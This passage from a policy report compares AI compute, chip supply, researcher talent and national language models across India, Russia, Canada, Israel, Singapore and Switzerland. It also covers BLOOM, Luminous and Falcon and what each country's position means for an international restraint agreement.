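Private plans are much larger than the mission. Europe 2031 lists three gigawatt-scale sites announced in India, one of 3 gigawatts and two of 1 gigawatt, and warns that projects of this size are more likely to be delayed there than in the United States or Europe. The largest is presumably the site planned at Jamnagar in Gujarat by Reliance, Mukesh Ambani's conglomerate. Google is spending $15 billion on a site at Visakhapatnam, on the east coast, and Amazon is spending $8.3 billion in Maharashtra. Reliance and its rival Adani have each pledged $100 billion or more over the coming decade, and OpenAI has agreed to rent 100 megawatts from the Tata group, with an option on a gigawatt.

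India's cloud data centres together now draw about 1.3 gigawatts, and the government expects that to grow four- or fivefold by 2030. Chips for the three sites alone would cost about $125 billion, so the pledges are plans rather than orders. If the sites open, most of their chips will probably run American models for Indian users. India would then be a host like the Gulf states, but with a home market of 1.4 billion people and less money.

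India is also trying to make chips. In July the cabinet approved a second semiconductor programme worth ₹1.27 lakh crore, about $14 billion, according to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026). That is twelve times the AI mission's budget. But the main factory under construction, Tata's at Dholera, will make chips on 28-nanometre and older processes, which are several generations too old for training AI.

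### The researchers who left

India's scarcest resource is people who have trained large models, and many who could have done so are in California. Ashish Vaswani, first author of the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, earned his undergraduate degree in eastern India and his doctorate in Los Angeles, then joined Google. MacroPolo, a Chicago think tank, found that about 5 percent of authors at a leading AI conference in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in India. Only about a fifth of those graduates still worked in India.

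Indian AI researchers usually earn their doctorates in the United States, because India has few strong doctoral programmes in the field and spends less than 0.7 percent of its economic output on research. American laboratories then hire them with the same pay and compute that draw researchers away from the Gulf. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, told Singh that India is short of researchers in model design and data curation, and that mass AI-literacy courses will not produce them.

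American policy now pushes some Indian researchers to return home. Per-country quotas make Indians wait decades for permanent residence, employers have faced a $100,000 fee for many new skilled-worker visas since September 2025, and the June cut-off applied even to foreign nationals living in the United States. Sarvam is opening an American office to recruit people of Indian origin, according to 金融界. Researchers who return will want a team worth joining and a cluster reserved for months, and a seven-day lease offers neither. Guaranteeing one or two teams several thousand chips for three years would probably bring back more people than a general scheme for returning scientists, and India already has idle chips.

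### Use first, build later

The Indian government's main goal for AI is to get it used. Takshashila counts eleven mentions of AI in the February 2026 budget speech, all of them about uses such as farming, public services and teaching. Nandan Nilekani, who led the creation of India's digital identity system, argued in 2024 that the country should leave giant models to Silicon Valley and build applications.

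The compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls severalfold a year, so India could build cheaply in two years what it builds at great cost today. Sahdev (2026) argues in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* that compute will get cheaper without a subsidy, whereas nobody else will collect good text and speech in India's many languages. India also has a record of bringing technology to very large numbers of people, as it did with digital identity and instant payments.

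But the argument depends on someone continuing to supply models. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that a state without access to the best models may be unable to defend its networks against attackers who have them. The obvious fallback is Chinese open-weight models, but India would then rely on a rival to keep publishing them. The two countries fought on their border in 2020, and India has banned hundreds of Chinese apps. Wide use of AI also creates security risks. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan report that criminals sell records of what companies have typed into AI services, including passwords and the network addresses of banks' core systems, for about $1,000 a terabyte.

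Nilekani is right about where most of the money should go, since a billion dollars is not enough to reach the frontier. India still needs to be able to run strong models on its own machines and to keep a team that knows how to train them. Woodward and Rogoyski think most states can gain control over running models, but almost none can train frontier models.

### India and unequal treaties

India has refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1968 because the treaty lets the five states that tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them and forbids all others to acquire them. Indian officials have called this nuclear apartheid. In 1996 India also blocked the treaty banning nuclear tests at the negotiations in Geneva. Other states adopted it anyway, but it cannot enter into force without India's ratification and is still not in force.

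India does accept limits that bind everyone. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which permits no state to keep such weapons. It admitted in 1997 that it had a stockpile, and it finished destroying the weapons by 2009.

India would see an AI agreement that let American and Chinese companies keep their best models, but stopped everyone else short of that level, as a repeat of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Biden administration's short-lived chip rule recently ranked countries in a similar way, capping India's purchases but not Japan's or Britain's. India would find it much easier to sign an agreement that set the same ceiling for every country and guaranteed access to models below it. If India stayed out of an agreement, on present evidence it would be some years before it could take advantage of being outside it. The risk would grow if Indian companies came to own the gigawatts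 of data center capacity they are planning.

### Russia's chips since 2022

Russia has good engineers and plenty of gas and nuclear power, but US export controls prohibit the sale of advanced AI chips to it. The United States extended these controls to chips made anywhere with American technology on 24 February 2022, the day of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Nvidia stopped its sales within weeks, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped making the processors that Russian companies had designed. Russia's own best factory, Mikron near Moscow, makes chips at about 90 nanometres, a process that was leading-edge around 2004.

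Russia's supercomputers from before the war are well documented because their owners entered them in the TOP500 ranking. The November 2021 list included seven Russian machines. Yandex, the country's largest internet company, owned three of them, with 3,776 Nvidia A100 chips in total. Sber, the state-controlled bank, owned two. The AI machines among the seven together have roughly the computing power of 1,500 H100s. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, they would need more than five years to perform 10^26 operations.

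Smugglers have since brought more chips into Russia. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported, from trade records, that an Indian pharmaceutical company, Shreya Life Sciences, had shipped 1,111 of Dell's most advanced servers to Russia between April and August of that year, for about $300 million. The US government sanctioned Shreya the same month. These servers usually hold eight chips of the H100 class, so Shreya may have supplied almost 9,000 chips, six times the 2021 total. That would still be little more than 1 percent of the number Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought into China.

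Nobody outside Russia knows how many AI chips the country has. If other importers together brought in as many as Shreya, Russia would have around 20,000 H100-equivalents, about twice as many as Mistral's training cluster, but scattered among banks, internet companies and the armed forces. If Russia pooled 10,000 of them for one model, OpenAI's Abilene site would have had 25 times as much compute a year ago, and a leading cluster would have about 125 times as much now, assuming fivefold annual growth. The lag formula would then put Russia fifteen months behind, and it would fall further behind each year that its stock failed to grow.

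The government's AI strategy, revised in 2024, sets a modest target of raising the country's supercomputing power from 0.073 exaflops in 2022 to 1 exaflop in 2030. The 2022 figure matches the sum of the seven TOP500 machines, so the target presumably uses the same measure. Germany's JUPITER alone reached 1 exaflop on that measure in November 2025.

Money is the lesser problem for Russia. Sber earned 1.6 trillion roubles (about $17 billion) in profit in 2024, enough to buy several large clusters at list price. But the state needs its half of Sber's dividends for the war, and smuggled chips sell at a heavy premium, without a warranty or support from the manufacturer.

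### GigaChat and Yandex

Sber trains the most ambitious Russian models, called GigaChat. In November 2025 it published the weights of GigaChat Ultra Preview, which has 702 billion parameters, 36 billion of them active for each token. Sber says it trained the model from scratch, but the design closely follows that of DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model released eleven months earlier. V3 has 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active. If GigaChat performed about as well as V3, and V3 trailed the frontier by the usual seven months, Sber was about a year and a half behind. Independent scores for Russian models are rare, so this estimate rests mostly on the similarity between the two designs.

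The estimation method used for Sarvam gives about 2 × 10^24 operations for pretraining on ten trillion tokens. Sber's two machines from 2021 would have needed half a year of full-time use to do that, so the bank has probably obtained newer chips.

Yandex relies more openly on China. It built YandexGPT 5 Pro, released in February 2025, on the weights of Alibaba's Qwen, though it trained a smaller version itself. T-Bank, an online bank, also adapts Qwen for its Russian-language models. Alexander Vedyakhin, Sber's deputy head, told Reuters in November 2025 that national language models were creating a new "nuclear club". He said Russia needed two or three original models and that retrained foreign models did not count.

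For most purposes the retrained models serve Russia better. A Russian company or army unit can download Chinese models that are four to nine months behind the frontier, adapt them and run them on a few hundred smuggled chips. Russian intelligence services can download GLM 5.3, which built working attacks on Firefox, as easily as anyone else. Sber's own work matters mainly because it gives Russia a fallback if China stops publishing its models and keeps a team in practice.

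### The engineers abroad

In December 2022 Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the total, had left the country that year, and that most still worked for Russian companies from abroad. The government has tried to keep the rest with low-interest mortgages and draft exemptions. Few of those who left were AI researchers, but people with foreign contacts and good English could leave most easily.

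The clearest loss was at Yandex. Its founder, Arkady Volozh, condemned the war in 2023, and in 2024 the Dutch parent company sold the Russian business to local investors for about $5 billion. The parent kept several foreign businesses and more than a thousand staff, renamed itself Nebius, and now builds AI data centres from its base in Amsterdam. In September 2025 Microsoft agreed to rent at least $17 billion of capacity from it. So engineers who once built Yandex's clusters now run far larger ones for American customers, using new Nvidia chips.

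### Chips from China

China is the only country that could sell Russia advanced AI chips in quantity without breaking its own laws. The United States has sanctioned Huawei since 2019, so the company has little to fear from Washington. Chinese banks, however, have grown wary of Russian payments since the United States threatened them with penalties in late 2023.

Supply is the larger obstacle. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, and Chinese developers want all it can produce. Shortages of high-bandwidth memory limit output. But 5 percent of 200,000 would be 10,000 chips, each somewhat weaker than an H100, and might increase Russia's stock by half. Beijing could spare that many if it wanted something from Moscow in return. It would probably be more reluctant to send the hundreds of thousands that a frontier attempt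 needs, since its own companies would have to go without. It would give up less by renting Russian companies time in Chinese data centres, and it could cut off their access.

### A veto and little to lose

Economic sanctions are the usual threat against a state that breaks an agreement, and Russia already faces most of them. Western governments have frozen about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves and cut its largest banks off from dollars. Russia can veto any attempt by the UN Security Council to add sanctions or order it to comply, and its nuclear weapons rule out the use of force against it.

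Russia's recent record on arms control is poor. In 2023 it suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and withdrew its ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty. That December, Russia and India were among the four states that voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which 152 states supported. A year later, India abstained on a similar resolution and Russia again voted against it.

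Russia would still gain from a pause by the leaders, because it would stop falling further behind. It might even sign an agreement to pause in exchange for sanctions relief, though it would probably refuse inspectors, as it did under New START. Outside an agreement, its quickest route to the frontier would be to steal a finished model, which takes far fewer chips to run than to train. American and Chinese companies could guard against that only by better protecting their model weights.

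China has the most leverage over Russia's chip supply. If China signed a restraint agreement, stopped publishing strong open-weight models, and stopped selling chips and renting out compute to countries that stayed out, Russia would be left with its smuggled chips and models a year or more behind the frontier. The United States would have good reason to doubt the agreement if China signed it but kept supplying Russia.

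## Canada, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland

Canada, Singapore and Switzerland have many more AI researchers for their size than India, which is short of people who can train large models. Israel has a long record of successful technology start-ups. If talent could make up for size, one of these four should have a model near the frontier.

### Researchers per head

Stanford HAI publishes a count of "AI authors and inventors", people outside China whose papers, datasets or models a data company has found:

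| Country | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 9,980 | 110.5 |
| Singapore | 6,610 | 109.5 |
| Canada | 31,450 | 76.2 |
| United States | 220,520 | 64.8 |
| Israel | 5,190 | 52.0 |
| France | 18,820 | 27.5 |
| South Korea | 5,960 | about 12 |

The density of researchers is a poor predictor of which countries build strong models. France has a quarter of Switzerland's density and South Korea about a tenth, yet Mistral and the Korean teams have trained better models than anyone in the four countries. The count is also very broad, with health care, image processing and software engineering among the most common specialities, and India has the second-highest total in the world although few of its teams are ready to train a large model.

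Training researchers is much cheaper than keeping them. A doctoral student needs a good supervisor and a few chips, which a small state can pay for. A researcher who wants to test ideas on the largest models needs thousands of chips and colleagues who have done so before. Researchers can also work for foreign companies without emigrating. Google has thousands of staff in Zurich, and in December 2024 OpenAI opened an office there by hiring three researchers from Google DeepMind. Meta hired all three about six months later.

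Canada attracted many researchers around 2020, but by 2025 more were leaving than arriving, and its net loss was about a quarter the size of the American net gain. The American gain has shrunk by more than 90 percent since 2022. Some of that drop may reflect a delay in the data, because a researcher who moves may not publish from the new address for a year. If the drop is real, small states may find it easier to keep the people they train.

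### The Toronto and Montreal schools

Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal kept working on neural networks when few funders elsewhere were interested. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, used two gaming graphics cards to train AlexNet, which recognised objects in photographs far better than rival programs. Google bought their three-person company a few months later for a reported $44 million. Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI, and other graduates of their universities joined Google, DeepMind and Meta.

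Canada adopted a national AI strategy in 2017, with C$125 million mostly for research institutes in Toronto, Montreal and Edmonton. American companies opened laboratories nearby to hire from them. DeepMind closed its Edmonton office in 2023 to cut costs.

### Cohere

Three former University of Toronto students, Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang, founded Cohere in 2019. Gomez had co-written the Transformer paper as an intern at Google. According to *‘Frontier fatalism’* (Dina, 2026), the company completed the first part of a funding round in October 2026 at a valuation of C$35.7 billion. It hopes to raise C$7 billion (about $5 billion) in total, which would cover Anthropic's compute bill for about six weeks.

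The Canadian government will invest up to C$1.6 billion of it, in stages. In return, Cohere made promises including 1,000 technical jobs and at least C$1.7 billion of additional computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030, according to *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). Cohere must also keep its Canadian headquarters, which is some protection against a sale like DeepMind's. It is unclear how much control the government gets. *Why Canada's Cohere stake has struck a nerve* (Scott, 2026) reports that investors were still asking about the terms several days after the announcement.

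Cohere signed a merger agreement in September with Aleph Alpha, a German company that makes small language models for companies and governments. The combined company will have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin (Deutscher 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). The retailer Schwarz Group, an Aleph Alpha investor, is leading the funding round. If regulators approve the merger, the Canadian government will have to share its influence over Cohere with the German government.

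Cohere's best general model, Command A+, came out in May 2026 and uses 25 billion of its 218 billion parameters for each token. Artificial Analysis' *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+* (2026) scored it level with Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small, cheap model from October 2025. Anthropic had said that Haiku was about as good at programming as its larger Sonnet 4, from May 2025, so Command A+ was roughly a year behind when it appeared. Artificial Analysis' *Command A+* gives it a score of 6 on the harder index the firm introduced in October, against a median of 23 for open-weight models of similar size. *Command A+* by Vals AI, another testing firm, ranks it last on two of ten benchmarks.

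These scores matter less to Cohere than they would to a company competing at the frontier. Frosst says the company has spent "orders of magnitude less" on training than some competitors, and its earlier Command A models run on two chips, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI champion Cohere is standing up the load-bearing walls*. A bank can therefore run the model on its own machines, where Cohere cannot see the data or switch the model off. Command A+ also made up answers less often than any other model in Artificial Analysis's knowledge test. It got only 9 percent right and usually declined to answer the rest, which a bank may prefer to a confident wrong answer.

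Customers seem to like Cohere's offer. The company's revenue was $240 million in 2025, and its annual recurring revenue grew by more than 165 percent in the year to September 2026. It received a "huge number" of inquiries after the June cut-off of Anthropic's models (BetaKit's *Did the Anthropic model ban prove Cohere is right about sovereign AI?*).

Cohere could use the new money to train bigger models. At $40,000 a chip, C$1.7 billion would buy at most 30,000 chips, eight times as many as Mistral used for Large 4. If Cohere had them all today, the lag formula would put it about nine months behind a leader with 500,000 chips. But Cohere has until 2030 to spend the money, and it also needs chips to serve its customers.

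### Canada's public computers

The Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, announced in December 2024, has a budget of C$2 billion, about $1.4 billion. Up to C$700 million is for private data centres, up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers, and C$300 million helps smaller companies pay for computing time. The first C$240 million went to Cohere to buy capacity at a data centre in Cambridge, Ontario, run by the American company CoreWeave.

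Canada has built much less public AI computing capacity. In 2025 three AI clusters opened at universities in Toronto, Quebec City and Edmonton, with roughly 300 H100s and 1,500 weaker chips between them. The largest item in the strategy, a national supercomputer costing up to C$705 million, was still a plan at the start of 2026. Even if the entire budget went to chips, it would buy about 12,500 at US$40,000 each, and thousands of academics would share them.

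Canada could do more, because it has plenty of hydroelectric power and came fourth in the data-centre comparison by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Its main problem is that American companies can use that power as easily as Cohere can.

### Israel sells its start-ups

AI21 Labs, founded in Tel Aviv in 2017, was once close to the frontier in model size. Its Jurassic-1, released in August 2021, had 178 billion parameters, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-3 from the year before. AI21 then raised a few hundred million dollars, while Microsoft put about $10 billion into OpenAI. AI21's later Jamba models competed mainly on efficiency, and by 2025 the company was concentrating on tools for businesses. In December 2025 the newspaper Calcalist reported that Nvidia was in talks to buy AI21 for $2 billion to $3 billion, mainly for its roughly 200 employees. Few governments would pay the equivalent $10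 million to $15 million per employee.

Israeli companies with useful technology have often ended up in American hands:

| Company | Buyer | Year | Price | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annapurna Labs | Amazon | 2015 | $350 million (reported) | Chip designs |
| Habana Labs | Intel | 2019 | $2 billion | AI processors |
| Mellanox | Nvidia | 2020 | $7 billion | Links between servers |
| Run:ai | Nvidia | 2024 | $700 million (reported) | Software for sharing AI chips |

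Annapurna's engineers went on to design Trainium, the Amazon chip that Anthropic uses to train Claude. Israel therefore contributes to the American frontier but has no control over it. Israeli companies that took state research grants need approval to transfer their know-how abroad and may have to repay up to six times the grant, but a buyer paying billions can afford that.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, has offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. Sutskever grew up partly in Jerusalem, and the Tel Aviv office lets SSI hire people who don't want to leave Israel. But SSI is an American company, and Israel could not direct its research, just as Britain cannot direct DeepMind's.

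The Israeli government chose Nebius, the Amsterdam company that split from Yandex, to build a national supercomputer with a state grant. Nebius's Israeli site has about 4,000 Nvidia B200 chips, about the size of Mistral's cluster, but Nebius also rents capacity there to commercial customers.

Israel's armed forces want models that no foreign company can withdraw. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit after press reports that it was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The Guardian and +972 Magazine had reported in March that Unit 8200, the main signals intelligence unit, was training a language model on about 100 billion words of Arabic, much of it intercepted. This is perhaps 2 percent of the text SK Telecom used for A.X K1, so the unit wanted a model that understood spoken Arabic dialects rather than a frontier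 one. To help build it, the unit called up reservists who worked for American technology companies. Few states can call back emigrants for their expertise this way, though reservists return to their employers when their service ends.

### Public models in Singapore and Switzerland

The government-funded programme AI Singapore began the country's main public model family, SEA-LION, in 2023 because American models handled languages such as Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese badly. SEA-LION was never meant to compete with GPT or Claude. AI Singapore trained the first large version, which had 7 billion parameters, on about a trillion tokens, using 256 Nvidia A100 chips for 22 days. By the usual formula, training required 4 × 10^22 operations, one five-hundredth of what GPT-4 took.

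Later versions of SEA-LION adapt open-weight models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, so most of the effort goes into collecting and checking text in Southeast Asian languages. That is a sensible use of the S$70 million (about $52 million) budget of the national programme behind it. Singapore would struggle to host a frontier cluster anyway. Its data centres had about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity in 2024, and the government had earlier stopped approving new ones for about three years because they used so much electricity.

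Switzerland trained a much larger public model. ETH Zurich, EPFL in Lausanne and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025 with its training data and code as well as its weights. The bigger version has 70 billion parameters, all of them active for each token, and learned from 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6 × 10^24 operations

This is about as much as Epoch AI estimates for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a much stronger model that came out four months later. Apertus performed roughly like Meta's Llama 3 models of 2024. Some of the difference resulted from the Swiss team's deliberate choices. The team left out websites whose owners had objected to AI training, even when the objection came after the text had been collected, and spent about 40 percent of the data on languages other than English. It also did not train the model to reason at length before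 answering. Moonshot did not have these constraints and had more experience training models.

A larger attempt would need a new machine. Alps, the supercomputer in Lugano that trained Apertus, has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips. It would take about nine months to reach the 10^26 line if it did nothing else, but Swiss scientists and weather forecasters also use it.

### Why the talent works for others

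Researchers with more chips can test more ideas, which makes them more valuable to their next employer. The companies with the largest clusters can therefore attract good people even when pay is equal, and they usually pay more. Most of these companies are American, so researchers trained in Switzerland or Canada often end up improving American models. The home country recovers some of the benefit through taxes, local offices and people who return. Joelle Pineau, a Montreal professor who ran Meta's main AI research laboratory, now works at Cohere, a Canadian company.

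A successful local company does not break this pattern by itself, because it attracts buyers. A government can block a sale, as Ottawa probably could with Cohere, but it cannot stop the staff from resigning. To keep them, it would have to offer them compute, and Israel, Singapore and Switzerland depend more than Canada on Washington's goodwill for that. The Biden administration's chip export rule would have capped sales to those three states but not to Canada.

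### A small team with a better method

A small country could make up for limited compute if one of its teams found a method that needed much less of it. The best precedent is AlexNet, with which three people using two gaming cards beat every established group in their field. Sutskever made this argument about SSI in November 2025. He pointed out that the Transformer also needed few chips, at most 64, and said that SSI had enough compute for research. He also accepted that compute becomes a main advantage once everyone uses the same method.

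Recent results give him some support. Motif's team of fewer than 30 people came within perhaps five months of the frontier on 768 chips. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, a 32-billion-parameter model from an American non-profit, matched Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters because its data was better chosen. But both teams used mostly known methods, and neither reached the frontier overall.

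Two more radical attempts came from Singapore and Montreal. In June 2025 the Singapore start-up Sapient Intelligence published a model with 27 million parameters that solved about 40 percent of the visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI-1 test. The test's organisers measured 32 percent on hidden puzzles and found that the novel design contributed little. Four months later Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, at Samsung's laboratory in Montreal, reached 45 percent with 7 million parameters. That beat Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, but by December OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had passed 90 percent. The two small models solve only the kind of puzzle they trained on and cannot hold a conversation or write a program.

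SSI offers little evidence either way, because it released no model in its first eighteen months. By 2025 it had around 20 employees and had raised about $3 billion from investors on the strength of Sutskever's record.

A team with one-fiftieth of a leader's compute would also need a method fifty times as efficient to draw level. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold progress a year, the whole field would take about twenty months to improve that much. The team would then have to keep the method secret, because a leader that learned it could apply it to fifty times as many chips. AI21's experience is typical. In 2024 it was among the first to build a large model that combined the Transformer with Mamba, a design that handles long texts more efficiently, and Nvidia now uses the same combination in its models.

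A breakthrough of this kind is therefore unlikely to give a small state a lasting lead while the large companies are free to copy it, but a restraint agreement might stop them from doing so. If the agreement capped training compute, a team in Zurich or Tel Aviv could stay below the cap, find a more efficient method, and pass companies that had promised not to train anything stronger. Inspectors looking for large clusters would not notice the team, so they would need help from the host country's government.

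## National language models that fell behind

Three projects outside the United States and China trained large models that raised national hopes, but none of them is near the frontier today. An international group built BLOOM on a French public supercomputer in 2022. The German company Aleph Alpha began selling its Luminous models that same year, and an Abu Dhabi government institute released Falcon 180B in 2023.

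| | BLOOM | Luminous (largest version) | Falcon 180B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | July 2022 | 2022 | September 2023 |
| Parameters | 176 billion | 70 billion | 180 billion |
| Training text (tokens) | 366 billion | about 588 billion | 3.5 trillion |
| Pretraining compute (operations) | 3.9 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| Share of the largest rival's compute | 15% | 10% | 18% |

The figures for Luminous come from LLM Reference's database entry *Aleph Alpha Luminous Models by Aleph Alpha*. The compute row uses the same formula as for SK Telecom's A.X K1. The largest rival is Google's PaLM for the two 2022 models and OpenAI's GPT-4 for Falcon.

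All three projects started with between a tenth and a fifth of the leader's compute. Chinese developers have worked with about a tenth and stayed roughly seven months behind, so limited initial compute does not explain why the three projects fell further behind.

### BLOOM

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, organised the development of the language model BLOOM with French language researchers under the name BigScience. The French state gave them computing time worth about €3 million on Jean Zay, a supercomputer near Paris. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 1,200 people registered as participants and that hundreds contributed directly. BigScience trained BLOOM on 384 Nvidia A100 chips for three and a half months. The model came out two years after OpenAI's GPT-3, matched it in size, and covered 46 human languages.

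BLOOM's design was out of date before training finished. In March 2022 DeepMind published experiments showing that developers had been making their models too big and training them on too little text. At the roughly 20 tokens per parameter DeepMind recommended, a model of BLOOM's size needed 3.5 trillion tokens. BigScience had collected 341 billion, and it repeated some of that text to add another 25 billion. Its grant was for this run, so it could not start a new one as a company with money left would have.

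Meta's LLaMA overtook BLOOM within seven months. Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, and its 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests, while BLOOM was no better than GPT-3. BigScience adapted BLOOM to follow instructions but never trained a larger successor. Anyone can still download BLOOM's weights.

Some of BLOOM's contributors moved to better-equipped teams. Daniel Hesslow and Julien Launay helped to train Falcon on more than ten times as many chips as BLOOM had used. Teven Le Scao, Lucile Saulnier and Thomas Wang joined Mistral and, with 15 others, wrote the October 2023 paper on its first model.

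### Luminous

Jonas Andrulis, a former Apple manager, co-founded Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg in 2019, and the German press called it the country's answer to OpenAI. Its commercial language model, Luminous, worked in English, German, French, Italian and Spanish. Aleph Alpha's *Performance Report Luminous* compares the 70-billion-parameter version with BLOOM and a Meta model of 175 billion parameters on 16 tasks, to make the case that a smaller model could keep up. Both of those models belonged to GPT-3's generation, and OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Four months later Meta released Llama 2 for free, which had as many parameters as Luminous but was trained on more than three times as much text.

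Aleph Alpha then announced its largest funding round, in November 2023, with more than $500 million from the retailer Schwarz Group, Bosch, SAP and others. The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* notes that this sum included research, business and licensing commitments. Deutscher puts the company's venture funding over its whole life at about $126 million, so at least three-quarters of the announced total was not payment for shares. Revenue in 2023 was less than €1 million, according to 中财网's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026).

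By September 2024 the company had stopped trying to outperform OpenAI and Meta. "Just having a European LLM is not sufficient as a business model," Andrulis said in an interview published by Fortune (2024). The company's next models, Pharia-1, had 7 billion parameters, a tenth as many as the largest Luminous model. The company now mainly sold software that let customers run other developers' models. One of its later research models, *llama-3_1-70b-tfree-hat-sft*, replaces the part of Meta's Llama 3.1 that splits text into tokens and keeps most of the rest.

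Schwarz, which owned more than a fifth of Aleph Alpha, gained influence as the strategy changed. A former head of Lidl's online shop became co-chief executive in August 2025, and Andrulis stepped down two months later. Early in 2026 the company cut about 50 jobs, and Andrulis left to start another AI business with the consultancy Roland Berger.

Canada's Cohere says its merger with Aleph Alpha still needs final approval from regulators. Cohere would keep Heidelberg as a research centre, and Aleph Alpha's shareholders would get about a tenth of the combined company. osna.fm's *Aleph Alpha Joins Cohere to Challenge US Tech Giants* says this split reflects the two firms' revenues. If so, Aleph Alpha earns roughly $27 million a year to Cohere's $240 million, which is far more than Aleph Alpha earned when it was selling Luminous. A person familiar with the plans told reporters that Aleph Alpha's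 contracts with Germany's digital ministry and the state of Baden-Württemberg were a major draw. Aleph Alpha may be training models again, since LLM Reference's *Aleph Alpha* lists two open-source models from this autumn, Kolibri 1 and Kolibri 1.1.

### Falcon 180B

Abu Dhabi's government-funded Technology Innovation Institute (TII) followed DeepMind's recipe and trained Falcon on 3.5 trillion tokens, the amount BLOOM had lacked. It rented up to 4,096 A100 chips from Amazon. TII did not publish the cost, but if the chips ran at half their peak speed, the run took about 6.7 million chip-hours, which would cost around $13 million at $2 an hour.

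*The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) called Falcon 180B one of the three best language models in the world, with GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 Large. Falcon's average score on Google's chosen tests was within half a percent of PaLM 2 Large's. But on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, Falcon scored 70.6 percent, compared with 70.0 for GPT-3.5 and 86.5 for GPT-4. The ranking also left out Anthropic's Claude 2, which had scored about 78 two months earlier. Falcon was level with GPT-3.5, which had been released to the public ten months before.

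Falcon was the strongest open model by a narrow margin. Llama 2 had scored about 69 with well under half the parameters. In December 2023, three months after Falcon's release, Mistral published Mixtral, which matched Falcon's score of 70.6 and used only 13 billion parameters for each token. Falcon was expensive to run by comparison. *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) gives Falcon's minimum memory as 320 gigabytes, as much as four of the best Nvidia chips of the time could hold. TII's licence also restricted companies that wanted to offer the model as a hosted service.

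Part of the team soon left. Launay, Hesslow and Baptiste Pannier founded Adaptive ML in Paris in 2023. Guilherme Penedo, who worked on Falcon's web text, went to Hugging Face and led the creation of FineWeb, a widely used open dataset. TII has continued the series with smaller models, such as Falcon 2 with 11 billion parameters in 2024 and Falcon-H1 with up to 34 billion in 2025. According to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, Abu Dhabi's flagship model in 2025 was K2 Think, a Qwen-based model from institutions other than TII.

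### Why one good model was not enough

BigScience, Aleph Alpha and TII each paid for one generation of large models. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, a developer that starts with 18 percent of the leader's compute and doesn't increase it will have less than 4 percent after one year and less than 1 percent after two. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that costs rise more slowly, by a factor of two to three and a half a year. To keep Falcon's place, TII would still have had to raise its spending from $13 million to between $100 million and $560 million by the autumn of 2026. Including experiments, the total would have been four to ten times higher.

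BigScience could not have raised that money, and Aleph Alpha would have struggled to. Abu Dhabi could have afforded it, since the first phase of its AI campus costs $30 billion. TII's retreat to small models must therefore have other causes as well.

One reason national models fall behind is that staff leave for better-equipped employers or start their own companies. Andrulis complained in October 2024 that the technology giants' model building was absorbing the world's talent (Hersey, 2024, *Big Tech's dive into AI is to guard market heft*). He had an interest in blaming the giants, but BLOOM's and Falcon's engineers did move on quickly.

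A lack of users did as much harm. People who download a model pay its developer nothing, and the developer cannot see where the model fails them. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it earned money from subscriptions and had millions of conversations to learn from. Aleph Alpha did charge for Luminous, but with revenue below €1 million it can't have learned much from customers either. Google and Microsoft can accept losses on a model that strengthens their other products. "They don't need to get a ROI on LLM investment," Andrulis told a conference, as quoted in BeBeez's *It's not hard to wire a lot of money to Nvidia* (2024).

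Free models then weakened the argument for continuing. A ministry that wanted a chatbot in its own language in 2022 had to train or buy one. From July 2023 it could adapt Llama 2 instead and get a better result than Luminous. Every later Llama, Mistral or Qwen release raised the standard a home-made model had to beat before anyone would use it.

### What governments do now

The CNAS index lists about 63 model projects. Of the 25 that disclose which model they started from, 14 used Meta's Llama. Models from Mistral, Google and Alibaba were the next most common, and BLOOM and Falcon were rarely used. Consensus Drift, by one of the index's creators, counted 36 uses of a base model in January 2026, and 35 of those involved Llama, Mistral, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen or OpenAI's speech model Whisper.

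Alibaba is gaining on the others. Before 2025, only one national project, Singapore's SEA-LION, used its Qwen models. One more project adopted Qwen in each quarter of 2025, and three of those four were in Thailand and the United Arab Emirates, both US partners.

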